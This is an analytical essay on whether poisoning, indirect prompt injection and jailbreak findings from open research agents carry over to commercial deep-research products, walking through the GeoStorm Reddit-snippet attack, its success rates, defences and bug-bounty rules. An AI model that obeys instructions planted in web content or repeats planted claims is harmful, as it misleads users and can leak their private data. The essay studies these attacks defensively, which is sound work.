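# Do security findings on open research agents transfer to deployed commercial systems?

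## What would it mean for a security finding to transfer?

A research agent, often sold as "deep research", is an AI system that takes an open-ended question, plans a search, reads many sources over several rounds and writes a report with citations. Google launched one in its Gemini app in December 2024, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025. These commercial research products run on the companies' own servers, and outsiders cannot see their prompts, search systems or safeguards. Academic groups and other developers also publish open research agents, such as STORM, WebThinker and gpt-researcher, whose code anyone can inspect and alter. Both kinds combine a backbone model, the language model that does the reading, planning and writing, with a framework, the code that assigns roles, calls search tools and passes text between steps.

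Security researchers mostly attack open agents because they can access their components. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, intercepted the search results sent to three open agents and added false text to them. They could not do this to OpenAI's or Google's product, where retrieval happens on the company's servers, and they thought it unethical to put false content on the live web instead. The experiments in *FORGE* (2026), a study of planted documents that steer an agent's later searches, also tested no commercial product. They ran offline on local copies of gpt-researcher, Perplexica and DeerFlow.

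Someone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini for research may well read about such a result and wonder whether to trust the next report it produces. The study tested a stand-in, a system used in place of the one the reader cares about.

Statisticians would call this a question of external validity, meaning whether a conclusion holds for people, settings or times outside the study. Even a sound study can lack it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives several examples. For years academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics, but when Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at bank cash machines in 1993, almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and abuse of human procedures. US regulators kept women of childbearing potential out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so doctors had dosing data mainly from men. Manufacturers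 calibrated pulse oximeters mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low blood oxygen in Black patients at nearly three times the rate for white patients. The cash machines are the closest parallel, because the part under study was strong and the system around it was weak. A commercial product could likewise be weaker than the open agent studied in its place, though it could also be stronger.

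### From question to report

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 studies, divides an agent's work into retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report generation. It separates retrieval from evidence integration because fetching a bad page and using its claims as evidence are different security failures.

Suppose a user asks which quiet dishwasher to buy for a small kitchen. The agent usually plans first, splitting the question into smaller ones (noise ratings, reliability, price, owners' complaints) and writing search queries for each.

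In retrieval, the agent sends those queries to a search engine and opens some of the results. The developer documentation for Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* estimates about 80 searches for a typical task. For the dishwasher, the results might include manufacturers' specifications, a magazine test and a Reddit thread in which owners complain about a pump. The agent then returns to planning and, unlike an ordinary search engine, can base new queries on what it has read. After reading the thread, it may search for that pump because of a stranger's comment, even though the user never asked about it.

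Next the agent weighs the evidence by dropping duplicates, settling conflicts between sources and picking the claims that will go into the report. Most systems leave this to the backbone model, which favors sources that look authoritative, recent and consistent with one another. But sources that agree may not be independent. Five pages praising the same dishwasher may all come from one marketing campaign.

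The report comes last and might rank three machines, with a citation after each claim. A reader can follow each citation to confirm that the page contains the claim, but that doesn't establish that the page is right.

Research agents plan their searches based on what they read, which makes earlier security findings harder to apply to them. Those findings came from studies of false documents planted in fixed collections from which a model draws its answers. Luo and colleagues point out that this work usually assumed an attacker who knew the user's question and could examine the retrieval software, and a system that searched only once. A research agent rewrites its own queries, relies on a commercial search engine and searches many times. Repeated searching can dilute the influence of a single false page, but it can also magnify it if the agent reads the page early and bases later searches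 on it.

### Three kinds of attack

Source poisoning means planting false or slanted content where an agent will read it, such as a comment in the Reddit thread recommending a nonexistent dishwasher brand. The comment need not contain any instructions. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent obeys them as if the user had given them. A jailbreak is a request phrased or routed so that a model gives harmful help it would normally refuse.

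| Attack | Who attacks | Who bears the harm | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source poisoning | Anyone who can publish or edit a page the agent reads | The user who relies on the report, and honest competitors | The report cites the planted content or repeats its claim |
| Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can place text where the agent reads it | The user, or the user's employer | The agent follows the planted instruction, by changing its answer or sending data out |
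| Jailbreak | The user | Third parties | The agent writes a detailed harmful report |

Each row needs a careful definition of "success." Zhang and colleagues record separately whether the agent received the planted text (exposure), whether the report cited the altered page, and whether it named the promoted item. A report can cite the altered Reddit thread for something harmless and never mention the fake brand. For injection, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) distinguishes inaccurate answers, such as recommending the wrong product, from exfiltration, in which private data leaves the system. For jailbreaks, counting refusals misses part of the harm. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) found that research agents wrote more structured and technically specific harmful reports than the same kind of model did on its own.

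The line between poisoning and injection is also less firm than the definitions suggest. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* observes that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, where the attacker misleads the agent in context and relies less on a bare command. A fake review written to persuade an AI falls between the two.

### Where a product can differ from an open agent

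*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the target of an attack as a model together with its configuration, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the settings that govern its output. On that view, a commercial product is a different target from an open agent even when both use the same model. There are at least eight differences to consider, and not all of them make the product more secure.

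The most obvious difference is the backbone model. Zhang and colleagues ran their open agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. OpenAI launched its product on an early version of its o3 reasoning model, with extra training to resist instructions found online. That should make the product safer against injection. It probably helps less against a plausible false review, because an agent's job is mostly to take in plausible web pages. Training for research may even make a model easier to jailbreak. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning on search tasks weakens a model's safety behaviour.

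A vendor's hidden prompts could make its product safer or less safe. They may instruct the model to distrust forum posts, and their secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to test an attack in advance. Secrecy does little to prevent the poisoning that Zhang and colleagues studied, though, because that attack requires no knowledge of the prompts. The prompts may also cast the model as a researcher, and *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* found that this role suppresses a model's awareness that it should refuse.

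A system's search index and the way it fetches pages determine which planted content can reach it. On the same 176 questions, user-generated pages such as Reddit threads and YouTube videos made up 17% to 19% of the open agents' citations, 12.1% of Gemini's and 0.4% of OpenAI's. A product that avoids such pages is safer from planted comments, although it may read pages that it does not cite. The effect of fetching is harder to predict. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that the three open agents make, so they see only a search snippet of about 25 words, and one planted sentence can make up much of it. When a commercial crawler gets the whole thread, that sentence is a smaller share of the text, but the crawler also picks up comments that no snippet would have shown.

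Filters mostly make products safer. OpenAI's *deep research system card* lists a blocklist, output classifiers and output filters among its measures against disallowed content. These are relevant to jailbreaks, but they wouldn't catch a false claim about a dishwasher, because it contains no disallowed content.

Access to mail and files makes a product more exposed because it gives an attacker something to steal. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* can draw on a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat if the user chooses. A test on an open agent that reads only the public web cannot show a leak of such private data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the same injection may do little in a tightly restricted agent but cause a data leak in one with broad access. The danger is greatest where an agent combines private data, untrusted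 content and a way to communicate with the outside. Vendors do limit this combination. For example, ChatGPT's deep research can read from connected apps but cannot write to them.

User confirmations help somewhat, because a user may spot a plan that has gone wrong. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the user sees a research plan and can edit it before the work starts, and ChatGPT offers the same. However, the agent reads most of its sources after that point, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through such checks without reading them get only the illusion of oversight. The check is useless against a jailbreak, because the attacker is the person who approves the plan.

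The commercial product also benefits from monitoring. A vendor can look for abuse across all its accounts and close the offending ones, whereas nobody watches a local copy of gpt-researcher. Monitoring should help most against jailbreaks, because the attacker needs an account with the vendor, while someone who plants a comment on Reddit for the agent to read does not.

Silent updates can make a product more or less vulnerable, so every result describes the product as it was when tested. Gemini's deep research has run on Gemini 1.5 Pro, then 2.0 Flash Thinking, then Gemini 3. Changes to data access can matter as much as a new model. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users chose which sources the agent could use, including connected apps. According to the current version, eligible connected apps are available automatically where permissions and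 workspace settings allow. A study done before that change would have tested a product that could reach less private data by default.

### Five things "it transfers" can mean

Open research agents and deployed commercial systems differ in so many ways that saying a finding "transfers" is too vague to check. It could mean at least five different things.

The most modest claim is that the product has the same type of weakness. Gemini cites pages that any visitor can add to, so a false comment can reach the agent. Google warns developers that the agent may process malicious web pages. Design documents and citation counts can do much to support this kind of claim, but they don't show how often an attack would succeed.

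A stronger claim is that the same attack works unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' data show how an attack can fail to transfer even when two systems share the weakness. STORM kept returning to 163 user-generated pages across related questions. Co-STORM, a related system with the same search tool and backbone model, kept returning to only 37 of those. An attacker who picked one of the 163 pages at random would have less than a one-in-four chance of picking one that Co-STORM also kept returning to. For the same reason, a product may still have the weakness even if one attack on it fails.

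Then there is the claim that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, is similar. Zhang and colleagues split the chance that a report mentions the promoted item into two factors:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention, given exposure)

For Co-STORM with one altered page, that was roughly 61% (retrieval) × 51% (persuasion), or 31%. A hypothetical product with the same persuasion rate that retrieved the altered page a tenth as often would have an overall rate of about 3%. Persuasion rates also vary between agents. Once the planted text had reached the agent, Co-STORM named the promoted item in 51% to 62% of reports, depending on how many pages the researchers altered, and OmniThink, another open agent, did so in 23% to 42%. The two agents shared a backbone model and a search tool, so the framework alone accounts for a large gap. An open agent's rate is therefore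 not a reliable estimate of a product's.

Some readers need only the ranking of systems to transfer, not the rate. A company choosing between two backbone models, for example, wants to know which one is harder to fool. Suppose planted pages fool model A in 40% of runs and model B in 20% when each runs inside gpt-researcher. The vendor of A then adds a good filter, and the ranking reverses: the finished product built on A fails in 5% of runs and the one built on B in 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues add that rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. They give the medical example of a trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

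The last claim is that the same defence helps. *FORGE* proposed keeping an agent's follow-up queries close to the user's original question. Luo and colleagues report that this lowered the infection rate, the study's measure of how far planted material spread, from 38.5% to 18.3% on a subset of ten queries. A vendor whose planner already works under such a limit would gain less from it, and for any vendor the limit would also restrict legitimate research, which often moves away from the original question. The defence may not carry over between attacks either. It did not stop an attack that plants a made-up criterion for comparing products, which Luo and colleagues tested in 3,520 sandboxed runs that also covered other attacks and defences.

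## How often have commercial research products been tested directly?

Academic researchers have rarely tested commercial research products directly. The fullest count comes from the November 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues at Peking University. They searched security and AI conferences and preprints for work from January 2023 to September 2026, then checked the papers that work cited and the papers that cited it. A study qualified if it dealt with a system that searches the web by itself and answers from the results, stated a threat model or security goal, and reported measurements. They excluded opinion pieces, vendor blogs and news reports, which left 34 studies.

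Of these, 19 (55.9%) used simulated or offline collections of pages and 11 (32.4%) used the live web. The other four inserted controlled material into real search results. The survey also records what kind of system each study examined, and a tally of its entries gives this breakdown:

| System studied | Simulated or offline | Material inserted into real results | Live web | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
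| Deep-research systems | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Search agents, which search repeatedly but give short answers | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| AI search engines | 9 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Systems that answer from retrieved documents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 19 | 4 | 11 | 34 |

Four of the nine studies used the live web, but an open agent on a researcher's own computer can search it too, so these studies did not necessarily test commercial products. They covered jailbreaks, guardrails, invented references and what an eavesdropper can infer from network traffic. The agents in the traffic study ran locally. The study of invented references included commercial models, but it had no attacker and examined errors that the systems make on their own.

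None of the nine ran an end-to-end poisoning test on a commercial research product. Such a test would involve planting a page where the product's own search could find it, then checking whether the final report changed.

### What the "none" leaves out

That result covers only part of the public evidence, because security firms usually announce flaws in commercial products on their own blogs, and the survey excluded vendor blogs and news coverage. Some findings are barely made public. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that prompt injection could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secret access keys. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid a reward, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the identifier the software industry uses to catalogue a known flaw. *FLARE-AI*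 (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model might have the same flaw.

The survey's abstract refers to "commercial products" in general, but its detailed finding covers only deep-research products and counts AI search engines separately. Luo and colleagues describe a live-web study that changed the recommendations of AI search systems by hiding instructions in third-party pages. They also cite a 2025 study, not among the 34, that used forum posts to lead commercial agents to malicious websites. So "none" means that the survey found no academic study up to September 2026 that poisoned a commercial deep-research product from end to end, not that nobody has manipulated a commercial AI system through web content.

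### Why outsiders rarely run the test

Commercial products are hard to test directly, mainly because they search on the vendor's servers, where outsiders can't alter the results. Someone who wants ChatGPT to read a false page has to publish it and wait for a search to find it.

Once text is posted publicly, other people can find it too, which is why Zhang and colleagues decided against posting theirs. A Reddit comment praising a nonexistent dishwasher would reach people who read the thread, as well as users of any other AI product that retrieved it. The ethical problem is worst for topics like medicine, where false advice could injure someone. A researcher could reduce the risk by setting up a new site about an invented product, but that would test a weaker attack, because a new site lacks the search ranking and credibility of an established thread.

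Luo and colleagues conclude that end-to-end tests of commercial products need the vendors' cooperation and should take place in controlled mirror environments, separate from the live service. They also want frozen snapshots of the web so that different teams can repeat a test on the same pages.

A vendor's terms of service may forbid direct testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. They found that the terms of popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, prohibited jailbreaks and attempts to get past safeguards, with no clear exception for research. To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Their evidence came informally from their own experience and that of colleagues, and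 they noted that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But it left out people who had been deterred from doing such research. A suspension can also disrupt a researcher's other projects, which often depend on the same account.

Even with permission, a tester has little control over the product. In their sandbox experiment, Luo and colleagues kept every model call identical until an attack page first appeared, so paired runs differed only from that point. A commercial product starts each run from scratch and may choose different searches. The tester therefore needs many more runs to separate the effect of the attack from ordinary variation, and the vendor may change the model before the runs finish.

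The results are also hard to interpret because an outsider sees little more than the research plan, the finished report and its citations. Suppose the report never mentions the planted dishwasher. The search may have missed the page, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have read it and rejected its claims. Choosing a more popular page might help the attacker if the search missed the first one, but might not if the model rejected its claims. Longpre and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with jailbreaks, where an outsider can't tell whether a moderation filter caught the request, the model declined it or the user interface cut off the answer.

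### Why a developer interface is not the consumer product

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using an API, which lets their software send requests to a vendor's model. They can then automate hundreds of runs and choose which model they test. But they often run the vendor's model inside an open framework, so they are testing the backbone model with someone else's prompts, planner and search engine. For example, the Cornell Tech study by Zhang and colleagues tested open agents that ran on an OpenAI model, which is different from testing ChatGPT's deep research.

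Google also offers developers its own research agent through an API. Testing that agent comes closer to testing the consumer app, because Google's system does the planning and searching. The app may still have different instructions, filters and connected data, so an API test could understate or overstate its security.

Developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted for *FLARE-AI* said that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it. Claude, for example, is available on a website, through an API and inside other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Yet most of the reporting systems in the paper's comparison have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. An academic paper that names only the model also omits the version and the route of access.

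### The case for protecting testers

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. One, the "legal safe harbor", is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the company's disclosure rules. In the US, a company could otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks. The company would treat the research as authorised and waive the terms of service that forbid it. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

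The "technical safe harbor" protects researchers' accounts, because a company that promises not to sue can still lock a researcher out. Under the proposal, universities or nonprofit bodies could approve researchers in advance. Alternatively, companies could run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts they had suspended by mistake.

Attackers may call themselves researchers, but protection under the proposal would depend on what they did. Someone who misused a flaw or ignored the disclosure rules would have no protection when the case was reviewed. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, which come after the event. It is harder for decisions about accounts, because a company has to decide quickly whether a stream of suspicious requests is an attack. The paper describes telling research from attacks as the main difficulty.

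Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) later took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, published a standard authorisation that organisations can adopt for good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop reports that the standard builds on a US Justice Department policy, announced four years earlier, of not prosecuting good-faith security research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also argues for conditional protection against lawsuits and account suspensions, and notes that companies could offer much of this protection by contract before any legislation passes.

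Actual policies are less consistent. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, 67% offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those whose policies covered only traditional flaws. The wording also matters. Longpre and colleagues objected to clauses that let a company alone decide who is acting in good faith. In its public bounty policy, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" on that question.

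A safe harbour would help jailbreak research most, because the tester needs only an account and permission. It would help poisoning research less, because a waiver from OpenAI doesn't bind Reddit, give outsiders access to OpenAI's search system, or protect people who read a false comment planted for a test.

### What bug bounties cover

Vendors mainly give outside testers permission through bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. Piao and colleagues found that only 40% of the 264 vendors ran one, and 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. When policies mentioned particular AI flaws, prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 cases, jailbreaking in 3 of 11 and hallucination in 1 of 7.

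Google set up an AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of qualifying attacks, an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists Gemini Apps in the highest reward tier, which presumably includes the Deep Research feature. Google wants users to report jailbreaks through the product's feedback button rather than through the programme.

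OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. The announcement lists the Browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products", so deep research may qualify. The public programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

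The rules suit exfiltration much better than source poisoning. A fake review that contains no instructions but leads to a bad dishwasher recommendation is hard to describe as hijacking, though OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. The 50% threshold could also exclude source poisoning. A result like that of the one-page attack on Co-STORM would fall short if OpenAI counted all runs (31%), but would just pass if it counted only runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page (51%).

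Vendors give several reasons for these limits. Piao and colleagues quote Google's explanation that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. Other vendors exclude AI flaws because the model is behaving as expected, the report shows no measurable security impact, or the behaviour doesn't recur consistently. OpenAI's stated reason was that some problems "cannot be fixed directly".

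These rules are sensible for deciding which reported problems to pay for and fix, but less convincing as a measure of risk. The "own session" argument leaves out the harm to third parties if a jailbroken agent writes a usable plan for hurting someone. The demand for consistency fits ordinary software better than a research agent with many users. A planted page that manipulates only one report in five falls well short of OpenAI's threshold, yet if 10,000 people ask about that topic, about 2,000 would get a manipulated report.

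## Does poisoning of user-written web pages carry over?

No academic study had poisoned a commercial research product end to end by September 2026, so the evidence on source poisoning is indirect. The best is a May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, who put the same questions to three open agents and two commercial ones. They simulated attacks on the open agents but could only tally which pages the commercial agents' reports cited.

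### How the simulation worked

Zhang and colleagues wrote 230 questions on 199 topics, choosing ones that were likely to bring up user-generated pages and where a false answer could do harm. They had GPT-5.1 rephrase each question ten times and filled in different cities and products, which gave 4,334 questions. To save money, they tested 176 of these, in 11 topics. Some asked how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service, where to have brunch in Detroit, or which of two vacuum cleaners is better. They expected factual questions to be harder to attack because authoritative sources dominate the search results, so their findings describe questions that suit an attacker rather than research questions in general. They also tested no questions in other languages.

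For each topic, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short passage promoting an invented product, restaurant or service. The passages contained no instructions to the agent, so the attack was source poisoning rather than prompt injection.

A program called GeoStorm sat between each agent and its search service. Whenever a search returned one of the chosen pages, GeoStorm added the planted text to the end of what the agent received, without posting anything online. If no search returned a chosen page, GeoStorm did nothing, because a real attacker can't force an agent to read a page.

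The three agents were STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All ran on GPT-4o-mini and got Google results through the same service, but they research differently. STORM asks questions from several perspectives, Co-STORM simulates a discussion among experts, and OmniThink builds a branching map of the topic.

The simulation made the attack easier in some ways. Zhang and colleagues chose target pages that had come up repeatedly in the agents' unaltered runs, and an outsider has no such records for ChatGPT or Gemini. They also gave the model that wrote the planted text 80% of the topic's questions to target. The same model then read the text inside the agents, so the text may have been more persuasive than it would be to a different model. But the researchers always put the planted text last, where an agent is most likely to miss it.

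### Exposure and persuasion

The overall mention rate is exactly exposure multiplied by persuasion (the mention rate given exposure). This is because the items were invented, so an agent that never received the planted text could not name one, and none did. The table shows the results with one altered page, beside the citation counts for all five systems.

| System | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention, all runs | User-generated pages among citations |
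|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 329 of 1,945 (16.9%) |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 924 of 4,956 (18.6%) |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 81 of 428 (18.9%) |
| Gemini Deep Research | no data | no data | no data | 623 of 5,157 (12.1%) |
| OpenAI deep research | no data | no data | no data | 3 of 748 (0.4%) |

In the study's headline result, agents mentioned the item 38% to 51% of the time when they retrieved the altered page. Over all runs, they mentioned it 21.7% to 37.1% of the time. The lower range is the better guide to a user's risk on an attacked topic, because the user can't know whether the agent will retrieve the altered page.

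Even the lower range may be too high, because Zhang and colleagues calculated it over "assigned" runs. Co-STORM's percentages are consistent with 39 mentions in 127 runs, although there were 176 questions. The other questions presumably had no suitable page to alter. Counting them as failed attacks would lower Co-STORM's rate to about 22%.

Which agent looks weakest also depends on the measure. Co-STORM was the easiest to influence in runs that retrieved the altered page, but STORM was influenced most often across all runs because it searches more widely and so retrieved that page more often.

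Co-STORM is easy to influence partly because it adds every snippet it retrieves to its notes. It cited the altered page in every run that retrieved the page. OmniThink keeps only the three passages that best match each section of its report, and it cited the page in 60% of such runs. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's and Google's frameworks resemble either of these or are stricter than both.

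Results varied by topic too. When Co-STORM received planted text about brunch, it named the invented recommendation in 89% of reports. For cryptocurrency the figure was 30%, and STORM never named the invented coin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model treats unknown names more cautiously when the question is about money. Each of these figures is based on a few dozen runs at most.

### Whole threads instead of snippets

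The main experiment used search snippets, which are all that the open agents get from Reddit. To approximate a commercial crawler, the team ran a second version with complete Reddit threads from an archive. A typical thread had about 1,000 words, and the planted text added about 130. That text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that full threads dilute the attack without neutralising it, and that Co-STORM's mention rate given exposure was comparable to its rate in the snippet test. However, they altered up to three pages in the thread test and compared it with the snippet test that altered one. Comparing it with the three-page snippet test shows a larger drop:

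| Agent | Given exposure: snippets | Given exposure: threads | All runs: snippets | All runs: threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61.9% | 52.5% | 40.9% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 52.4% | 40.6% | 45.8% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 41.7% | 29.7% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

For a commercial product that reads whole pages, 18% to 31% is a more relevant starting point than the headline figure, though it still comes from an old, small model inside an open framework.

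### What Gemini's citations show

The team ran the 176 questions through two commercial models available to developers, OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research and Google's deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025. They did not measure exposure or persuasion on either model.

User-generated pages make up 12.1% of Gemini's citations, a lower share than for the open agents, but its reports are long. It cited about 29 pages per report, of which 3.5 were user-generated, compared with 1.9 for Co-STORM. In every topic, it cited the same user-generated page for at least two questions, and it cited one YouTube video for 19 questions about Xfinity. An agent has to retrieve a page before citing it, so these counts are a minimum for how often Gemini retrieves user-generated pages.

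Zhang and colleagues infer that Gemini is "at least as vulnerable" as the open agents at the citation level. This suggests that the systems share a type of weakness, but it doesn't show how often an attack on Gemini would succeed. Suppose planted text reached Gemini in 60% of runs, about as often as it reached Co-STORM. The attack would succeed in 30% of runs if Gemini then repeated the planted claim half the time, but in only 3% if it did so one time in 20.

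The 12.1% of Gemini's citations that were user-generated also includes pages that are harder to poison than a Reddit thread. YouTube accounted for 31.9% of these citations, and a stranger can comment under someone else's video but can't change it. Reddit accounted for 58.1%, or about 7% of all Gemini's citations. Google's models can process YouTube videos directly, but Zhang and colleagues did not test planted audio or video.

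### What OpenAI's citations show

OpenAI's agent cited two Medium posts and one Wikipedia article across 176 reports, and nothing from Reddit. Almost all its other citations were to established media, government sites and official product pages. Zhang and colleagues think OpenAI probably filters sources by quality. If it does, a poisoned Reddit thread would rarely appear among the citations, though the agent might still read the thread and be influenced by its claims.

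Citation counts reflect retrieval more closely in some systems than in others. User-generated pages made up 16.7% of what Co-STORM retrieved and 16.9% of what it cited. *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* (Linehan, 2026), an analysis for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, found a much larger gap in ChatGPT's ordinary search. ChatGPT cited only 1.93% of the pages it received through a dedicated Reddit channel, and Reddit supplied 67.8% of all the pages ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite.

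Linehan concludes that ChatGPT uses Reddit heavily for context without giving it credit. The data don't fully support this because, as Linehan acknowledges, ChatGPT may never have opened many of the Reddit pages. Deep research may also choose its sources differently from ordinary search. But the figures show that a product can retrieve far more from Reddit than it cites, so OpenAI's 0.4% is not an estimate of exposure.

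Zhang and colleagues wrote that they could observe only cited pages on closed systems. However, according to OpenAI's *Deep research* guide for developers, the API's output also lists the model's web searches and actions such as opening a page. A repeat of the study could use those records to check how often the agent opens Reddit threads that it doesn't cite.

The two products' shares differ about thirtyfold, much more than Gemini's differs from the open agents', so "commercial systems" is not a useful category on this measure. Press coverage mostly ignored these differences. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presented the research as a finding about the agents behind "tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search", although the team had attacked neither. Zhang told the site that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website "almost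 the same". That may be true of the open agents, but it is hard to reconcile with the citations from OpenAI's product.

### The tested versions are already out of date

The team tested OpenAI's model through the API, but ChatGPT also asks the user clarifying questions and rewrites the request in more detail before the same kind of model starts work. OpenAI's sample rewriting prompt for developers includes an instruction to favour official sites and reputable shops over "SEO-heavy blogs" for product research. ChatGPT's own prompt is not public, but if it includes a similar instruction, ChatGPT's reports may cite even fewer user-generated pages than the API's did.

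Nobody can now easily repeat the commercial half of the study. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini-deep-research for API shutdown on July 23, 2026, according to a *Deprecation notice* on its developer forum. In April, before the paper came out, *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced new Google agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The standard one replaced the December preview, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*. The open half can be repeated only until OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o mini, which it plans to do on January 14, 2027. Researchers could still run the open agents on another model, but that would be a new experiment.

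The sources a system cites can change faster than its model does. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), using data from the tracking firm Promptwatch, reported that Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT Search averaged 3.83% in the three weeks to August 7, 2026, then fell to 0.52% by the middle of the month. Reddit's share in Google's AI Mode fell by 31% over the same period. Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data collection. Zhang and colleagues captured search results at one moment and did not check how those results changed, so they list stability over time as an open question.

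### Would the defences carry over?

The simplest defence the team tried was to drop every result from eight user-generated sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This removed about two of the 12.5 pages Co-STORM retrieved per question. The average quality score, assigned by another language model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that none of their defences works without making the reports worse. They argue that such scores barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience, such as what owners say about a dishwasher after two years. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. The loss would also differ between products. OpenAI's agent already cites almost nothing from these sites, whereas Gemini would lose about one citation in eight.

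A language model could also screen each retrieved page for signs of manipulation. The team estimated that this would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if it covered only user-generated pages, and 33% to 61% if it covered all pages. They call screening prohibitively expensive, but the cost of screening only user-generated pages doesn't look prohibitive for a large vendor. The estimate also doesn't cover how many planted passages screening would catch.

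The result was clearer for perplexity filters, which discard text that a language model rates as unlikely. These filters work against some older poisoning attacks, whose machine-optimised text reads like gibberish. Here the planted passages were slightly more fluent than real ones, so a filter would have removed genuine comments first. This finding should carry over to commercial products better than most, because it depends on the planted text and not on the agent that reads it.

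Finally, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. Poisoned reports resembled clean reports on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions within a topic resembled each other. The researchers conclude from this that output filtering is ineffective. This is weak evidence, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions, even if one of the two is poisoned.

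### Supplements and real attempts

In the main experiment, the two supplement topics produced almost no exposure because few user-generated pages kept coming up for them. A revised version of the paper describes supplement questions closer to real use. The team took Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take substances with little formal evidence behind them, such as research peptides and off-label longevity drugs, and had a language model rewrite each post as a single question for an agent.

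Companies that sell such substances may already be planting content on Reddit. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). In their announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators blamed companies that were using the forum to get into AI search results. A moderator later told 404 Media about an apparently ordinary user who asked for advice about cholesterol, collected replies, and then edited the post to add a link to an app. The moderator believed that the app's makers were behind the post and deleted the thread.

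These accounts are evidence that people have tried to change chatbots' answers, but not that they succeeded. They also bear on how long planted comments survive moderation, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure. Reddit told 404 Media that it has sophisticated systems for detecting inauthentic behaviour. Zhang responds to such reassurances that a planted restaurant tip looks much like a real one, and moderators can't ban all restaurant tips. If moderators removed half of all planted comments before any search engine indexed them, exposure and the overall success rate would both halve, for open agents and commercial products alike.

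## Are commercial products swayed by manipulated sources?

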